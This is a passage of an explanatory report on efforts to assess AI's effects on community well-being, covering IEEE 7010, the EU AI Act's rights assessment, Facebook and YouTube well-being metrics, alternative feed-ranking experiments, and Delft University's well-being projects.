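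The larger addition is shared testing. Governments or nonprofits would set it up with developers, because few companies have the money, range of expertise or diversity of views to do it well on their own. The common system would specify what data to collect, how often, and how to analyze it. Companies could choose to use it for free, and outside organizations would check its quality. Havrda and Rakova expect companies to join in order to protect their reputations and manage risk. In time, the evidence could also support regulation.

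Havrda and Rakova would at first give the results to the companies in confidence, because the findings may be uncertain and companies will not take part unless they trust the system. That is a reasonable way to start, but the weak point is that they set no date or condition for publication. Residents of the pilot city could take part in an assessment and never learn what it found. This conflicts with the proposal's point 5, which would give communities access to information about how others use their data.

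### What voluntary assessment leaves to the developer

Under IEEE 7010, the developer decides whether to do an assessment, which indicators to use and how to respond to the results. A company that makes staff-scheduling software could measure how much time employees save but not how much control they feel they have over their working day. It could do this in good faith, since time is easier to measure. Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab (2024), in *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI*, say more generally that, without adequate norms, developers may put their own interests ahead of a useful assessment. They suggest that a fixed template for the process would limit this discretion.

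Schiff and colleagues have partial replies. Under IEEE 7010, an organization should record where each indicator came from, why it chose that indicator and how it adapted it, so an outsider who saw the record could spot a self-serving choice. Consultation should also bring up effects that the developer would rather not measure. But the organization runs the consultation, and Schiff and colleagues say only that the organization "can" report externally. They also argue that nobody could write a complete list matching each kind of harm to a fix, because systems and settings vary too much. That is a good reason to let companies choose how to repair a harm, but it doesn't justify letting them choose whether to repair it.

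Harms that many systems cause together are a harder problem. Schiff and colleagues note in *Principles to Practices* that many of AI's harms arise this way, but their proposed remedy still examines one organization's system at a time. Shared testing might help, since one body could compare results from many products, but Havrda and Rakova do not explain how that body would combine them.

Schiff and colleagues also concede that guidance is currently "the most challenging issue". A framework broad enough to cover every area of life gives developers little help in deciding what to do next. They propose writing guidance for particular sectors, types of system and uses, with help from policymakers and the people affected. There is little sign that this has happened for IEEE 7010. *IEEE 7010-2020*, the standard's entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, had no use cases as of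 May 2026. This is weak evidence, because users have to submit their own cases and many may not bother.

### Laws and standards in 2026

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the main international standards for assessing AI's effects oblige anyone to measure community well-being. The closest legal duty is the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, it applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain users of AI in credit and insurance, before they first use a high-risk system. "High-risk" covers uses such as hiring, education and access to benefits. The organization has to describe:

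- how it will use the system, for how long and how often;
- which people and groups the system is likely to affect, and what harm they risk;
- how humans will oversee the system;
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

It then has to notify a public authority of the results and update the assessment if the facts change.

The Article 27 assessment is stronger than IEEE 7010 in some ways, because it is compulsory and an authority receives the results. But it deals with risks to rights, which are narrower than well-being, and the organization can complete it on paper. It requires no baseline, no indicators and no survey of the people affected. A city could comply fully and still not know whether its residents' lives had improved or worsened. Governments could add IEEE 7010's repeated measurements to a legal duty like this one, much as Schiff and colleagues recommended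 in 2020.

The duty does not apply yet. The Council of the EU (2026) and the European Parliament adopted an amending regulation that moved the date for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* (2026). It also lets organizations reuse parts of the data protection assessments that EU law already requires. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomes the decision to keep the rights assessment but warns that this shortcut could narrow it to data protection. A narrower assessment would give a community even less information about its well-being.

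ISO/IEC 42005 is the international standard closest to IEEE 7010. Skoric and colleagues listed it as unfinished in 2024, and ISO and IEC published it in 2025. It gives organizations guidance on assessing an AI system's effects on individuals, groups and society, but imposes no requirements.

### What IEEE and Schiff have done since

IEEE is continuing the work through its Global AI Systems Flourishing Initiative, which uses "flourishing" to mean human well-being together with the social, institutional and ecological conditions that sustain it. The initiative plans to produce guidelines and recommended indicators, hold workshops and propose extensions to IEEE 7010. One aim is to help schools, municipalities and civil society groups adapt well-being measures to local conditions. That aim is closer than IEEE 7010 to what Musikanski and colleagues wanted. Participants do not have to be IEEE members.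 IEEE has listed no results so far, and nothing in its plans would make assessment compulsory.

Schiff has done only a little more work on well-being. In *Public engagement*, he lists two talks from 2021, one on applying IEEE 7010 and one on AI's effects on well-being. That year he and Luisa Nazareno also published a study of automation, AI and workers' well-being. His list of journal articles runs to April 2026, and none of the later ones has well-being in its title. He has worked on related subjects, including auditing AI ethics and ways to reconcile competing ethical frameworks, standards and regulations. According to Purdue University's *Purdue faculty receives NSF grant*, he and Nazareno have since won $210,000 to study how predictions about AI and work influence policymakers, business leaders and workers. The project builds on their research on workers' well-being.

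## What happened when people tried it?

The first organized response to the proposal came in late 2020, when the journal that had published it, the *International Journal of Community Well-Being*, devoted its first special issue to AI. The Happiness Alliance lists three themes for the articles. They match the proposal's components of measurement, community participation and AI built for well-being, except that the third theme also covers AI that harms a community's well-being.

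Much of the journal issue argues about what AI could do for communities rather than measuring what it has done. *Leveraging Digital Intelligence for Community Well-Being* (Narayan, 2020) questions the idea that innovation and economic growth bring well-being, and offers a framework for using AI differently. *Artificial Intelligence's Role in Community Engagement within the Democratic Process* (Havrda, 2020) suggests that AI could improve public debate and let more citizens take part in local decisions. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Community Planning* (Hollander, 2020) reviews the risks and opportunities of using AI to summarize what residents tell planners on social media.

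### Well-being metrics at Facebook and YouTube

*Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) looked at what companies had already tried. Most AI systems optimize, meaning that they look for the output that scores highest on some formula, and managers do much the same when they judge a team by a number. Stray proposed including well-being measures in both the formulas and the numbers managers use, and found two large platforms that seemed to have done so. The account relies on public posts, published interviews, financial reports and papers by employees, so it mostly contains what the companies chose to disclose. At the time, Stray worked at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose donors include Facebook and Google, though neither company funded the article.

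In December 2017 Facebook's researchers published a post on social media and well-being. They wrote that interacting with friends can be good for people, while passively scrolling may make them feel worse. A month later the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told product teams to aim for "meaningful social interactions". Stray reconstructs how this goal reached the News Feed, the stream of posts that each user sees:

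1. Facebook asked a panel of thousands of users which content they had found most meaningful.
2. The number of interactions that people reported as meaningful became a goal for the product team.
3. Engineers built a model that used a person's past behavior and a post's content to predict whether the post would lead to such an interaction.
4. The News Feed ranked posts with high predictions nearer the top.

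YouTube first relied on watch time. In the early 2010s, one of its engineering managers argued that people who watch seven minutes of a ten-minute video are happier than people who watch all of a one-minute video. Stray doubts this, citing research in which people with limited self-control watched more television than they thought good for them and had lower well-being. Around 2015, YouTube started asking users whether they were satisfied with particular recommendations, and its engineers later described a system that weighed satisfaction, including likes and ratings, alongside clicks and other engagement. YouTube did not call this well-being, but Stray treats the two as analogous. The comparison is loose, because a person can enjoy every video and still regret spending the evening watching.

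Neither company published evidence that its users were better off, or even that its own metric had improved, but both reported some effects on their business. Facebook told investors that changes to video had cut the time people spent on the site by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day, in the last quarter of 2017. YouTube stopped recommending tabloid-style videos and lost half a percent of watch time within three weeks, but after three months watch time had recovered and grown. These figures suggest that a company will sometimes give up engagement, at least for a while. The YouTube example concerns a decision about content, so it provides little evidence about the satisfaction surveys.

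Stray found no record that either company had consulted users about what to measure. Survey panelists supplied data for a goal that someone else had set. People who don't use the platforms were not involved, and neither metric accounted for existing communities such as cities or discussion groups. These omissions matter because a system can serve each of its users well and still harm a community. Stray gives the example of a navigation app that saves drivers time by sending them down a formerly quiet street, which increases traffic for the residents.

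Stray therefore recommends that a company decide which community it means to benefit, choose a metric with that community's help, use the metric to judge the team and adjust the algorithm, evaluate the results, and be open about the process. The article's best example of participation is WeBuildAI, a project with a nonprofit that delivers donated food. Researchers helped the nonprofit, its volunteer drivers and the charities receiving the food build models of their priorities, such as short journeys or deliveries to poorer neighborhoods. For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients, and a voting rule combines the rankings. Stray leaves open how to do this on a platform with billions of users.

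### How Facebook's metric backfired

Stray also warned about gaming. Under Goodhart's law, when a measure becomes a target, people change their behavior to raise it, and it no longer indicates what it used to. A year later, leaked documents showed that this had already happened at Facebook. In the *Wall Street Journal* investigation *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe an internal points system for meaningful social interactions. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment was worth 30. Facebook then adjusted the totals according to how closely the people were connected.

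This system counted behavior, although Facebook had told investors about surveys. Before any adjustment, 100 significant comments earned a post as many points as 3,000 likes, and people comment a lot when they are arguing. An angry-face emoji counted as five likes (Nieman Lab, 2021). One BuzzFeed post about things that white people are "guilty of saying" drew 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race.

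After Facebook introduced a new ranking algorithm, BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to the company that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Facebook's researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had gone from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and that the team blamed the algorithm. Both had reasons to blame Facebook, since BuzzFeed was losing traffic and a party might not want to take responsibility for its own tone. But Facebook's data scientists reached a similar conclusion in their own research, which found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new ranking favored.

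The change did some good, because content from close connections was more trustworthy and users found it more meaningful. But in surveys in the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook that the quality of their feeds had declined. The accusation in the documents was that the formula rewarded people for making arguments worse. Facebook replied that its ranking did not cause the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades, which is a fair answer to a broader accusation than that one.

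Facebook also had a business motive for the change. Users had been commenting, liking and resharing less during 2017, as Metz also reported from internal documents in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. The new formula slowed the fall in comments and mostly helped the number of daily users, though time on the site fell. In 2020 staff proposed removing a boost for posts that were likely to travel through long chains of reshares. Facebook had already tried this for civic and health content, where early tests reduced the spread of false information. According to a staff memo, Zuckerberg would not extend it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", MSI being the company's abbreviation for meaningful social interactions. Facebook had introduced this metric in the name of users' well-being, but was now using it as a reason to reject a change that might have helped them. Stray advised companies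 to keep monitoring metrics and replace them when they go wrong, but a company will be slow to replace a metric that is also good for business.

### Experiments with other ways of ranking

Researchers outside the platforms have since publicly tested alternative ranking systems. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues studied 9,386 people who used a browser extension that could change what they saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned each person either the platforms' usual ranking or one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted posts showing qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from 95 sources across the political spectrum.

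Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Daily time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes, and time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and the researchers found no effect on well-being.

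The last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team designed four of the rankings to reduce polarization and the fifth to improve people's knowledge of the news. Nobody has yet tested a ranking built for well-being on this scale. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, and most social media use is on phones. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a more civil feed makes people's lives better. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* describes another experiment in which alternatives to engagement-based ranking had encouraging results, but there too the benefits were more accurate and less polarized beliefs.

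Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, partly because journalists and politicians would adapt their posts to succeed under it. Facebook's experience suggests that some would do so by gaming it. The experiment could not test this because it changed only the participants' feeds, so publishers had no reason to respond. A ranking that rewards compassionate language might lead to more compassion or only to more posts that imitate it. Some evidence may come soon. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, several team members are building a system that will offer such feeds to users of the social network Bluesky.

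### My Wellness Check

In early 2020, administrators at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands asked design researchers there how to support students and staff during the COVID-19 lockdown. This led to My Wellness Check, which combined a repeated survey with a process for acting on the answers. *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* (van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert, 2023) describes the project.

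The researchers interviewed about 15 students and seven staff to find out what mattered to them, then watched over video as about 40 students completed a draft survey and commented on it. The finished survey combined standard questions, such as life satisfaction, with local ones, such as the quality of people's workspace at home. It ran eight times between June 2020 and November 2021, five times for students and three for staff. The paper reports 20,311 participants, but this is the total across all eight rounds, so anyone who took part in several rounds is counted more than once.

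After each round of the survey, 20 to 40 people met online, including student representatives, psychologists, deans and senior administrators. Each had read several hundred written answers beforehand. They listed needs and ideas, discussed which were urgent and feasible, and sent the list to the university's leaders. The university then paid for ergonomic chairs and desks, held a week of well-being activities and advised managers to write warmer emails. PhD students who had missed chance meetings got online "speed dating" with random colleagues. The next survey measured how people were doing, and the process was repeated.

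The student results changed considerably over the 17 months:

| | June 2020 | Autumn 2020 | March 2021 | June 2021 | Nov. 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (0–10) | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Often feel lonely | 31% | 40% | 42% | 36% | 36% |
| Feel they belong at the university | 57% | 41% | 41% | 38% | 33% |

Life satisfaction had mostly recovered by the end, but nobody can tell how much My Wellness Check contributed. Restrictions changed over the same period, there was no comparison university, and van der Maden and colleagues acknowledge that they did not statistically evaluate any of the actions. Only 1,492 of the university's 27,270 students (about 5%) completed the last survey, and they may have differed from the rest.

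The researchers compare the system to a thermostat, which turns the heating up when a room is cold and down when it is warm enough. Once well-being returned to a normal range, they write, the university could go back to business as usual. Their own data suggest that a university tracking only life satisfaction would have done so too early. In November 2021, life satisfaction was close to where it had started, but the share of students who felt they belonged at the university was the lowest of all five rounds.

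The questionnaire was the only part that the researchers tested by experiment. In June 2021 they randomly gave students either My Wellness Check or one of two established surveys. Answers to My Wellness Check accounted for 75% of the variation in students' life satisfaction, compared with 51% and 42% for the other two. Part of this advantage probably comes from My Wellness Check having many more items, since adding items nearly always improves this kind of fit. Its checkbox items alone accounted for 53%. Students found My Wellness Check more worthwhile and engaging than the other surveys, but also more tiring.

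My Wellness Check served a community with little that most people would call AI, and it did not measure AI's effect on that community. The researchers applied the theory of an intelligent agent, which senses its surroundings, compares them with a goal and acts. They used the survey for sensing, and people did nearly everything else. The project is a good example of the participation that Musikanski and colleagues wanted. A university could use the same surveys to track students before and after it introduced a chatbot.

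### The Positive AI design method

The same group then turned to AI products. *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) sets out the difficulties of designing AI for well-being. One is that an algorithm can adjust to clicks very quickly, while well-being changes slowly, so engineers are tempted to optimize whatever responds fastest.

The group responded with a five-phase method, described in *Developing and evaluating a design method for positive artificial intelligence* (van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert, 2024). Designers first study how a system affects its users' well-being, then choose ways to measure those effects, design changes, build and test them, and start again with what they have learned. The method draws on IEEE 7010 but gives designers more help in turning measurements into product changes.

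Three master's students at Delft tried the method. One designed a dating app that matches people on values and life goals as well as looks. Another designed a food app that suggests meals to suit the people eating together as well as the user's diet. The third designed a Spotify feature that introduces listeners to unfamiliar genres. The method's inventors judged that it had kept the students' attention on well-being. The students were satisfied with the outcome, but the amount of literature had overwhelmed them, and they were unsure about some of the steps, with one saying, "You don't really know when you are doing it right."

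Their designs also repeated old problems. The food app would use facial recognition to identify who is at the table, which could reduce diners' privacy. The student working on music measured well-being by engagement with unfamiliar genres, on the theory that variety leads to personal growth. Facebook had used similar reasoning when it treated comments as a sign of well-being.

Seventeen experts then gave the three ideas moderately high scores for realism, benefit to well-being, commercial appeal and feasibility. They read illustrated stories of 700 to 900 words about the apps but never used them. The method's inventors had written the stories with the students, and two experts remarked that the stories were too positive. The inventors had also coached the students every week. The study had no comparison group of students asked to design for well-being without the method, so the ratings cannot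 show that the method made the ideas better. Van der Maden and colleagues call for such a comparison and for trials with professional designers.

### The field in 2026

Six years after the proposal, the field has a shared vocabulary and a few groups that build on each other's work, but very few results about communities. The Delft researchers, who cite the proposal, Stray and IEEE 7010, have made the most sustained attempt to put the ideas into practice. The better experiments on AI's social effects come from people who study polarization or human-computer interaction, and they test individuals rather than communities.

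The clearest gap is the lack of studies that follow a community's well-being from before an AI system is introduced until after. In 2020 Stray knew of no published study that had compared users and non-users before and after an algorithm changed, although IEEE 7010 recommends much the same design. Neither the platform cases nor the Delft projects fill the gap. My Wellness Check had the closest design, asking the same community many of the same questions over 17 months, but it followed the effects of a pandemic, not of a new AI system. Makridis and Mishra's study of US cities covered many communities, but used job postings as a proxy for AI.

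Studies of individuals are further ahead than studies of communities. A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the survey can't show whether AI makes people lonely or lonely people turn to AI. About 93% of the young people had at least one strong friendship in person, so AI had not replaced human friends for most of them.

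An experiment published the same month, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives better evidence of cause. In it, 625 active ChatGPT users agreed to stop using AI assistants and were randomly assigned to do so for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely, and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. They also met more people in person and spent more time socializing. Most of them had used AI mainly for productivity, so the effect didn't depend on treating it as a friend. But participants knew which group they were in, and those who expected a break from AI to help may have reported feeling better for that reason.

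Some participants said that without AI they had asked other people for help. Zhao and colleagues measured loneliness in the person who asked, but the colleague or neighbor who helped also had a conversation, so such a study could miss part of the effect on a community. In a town where nearly everyone uses AI, people may have less contact with each other both because they ask for help less and because fewer people ask them.
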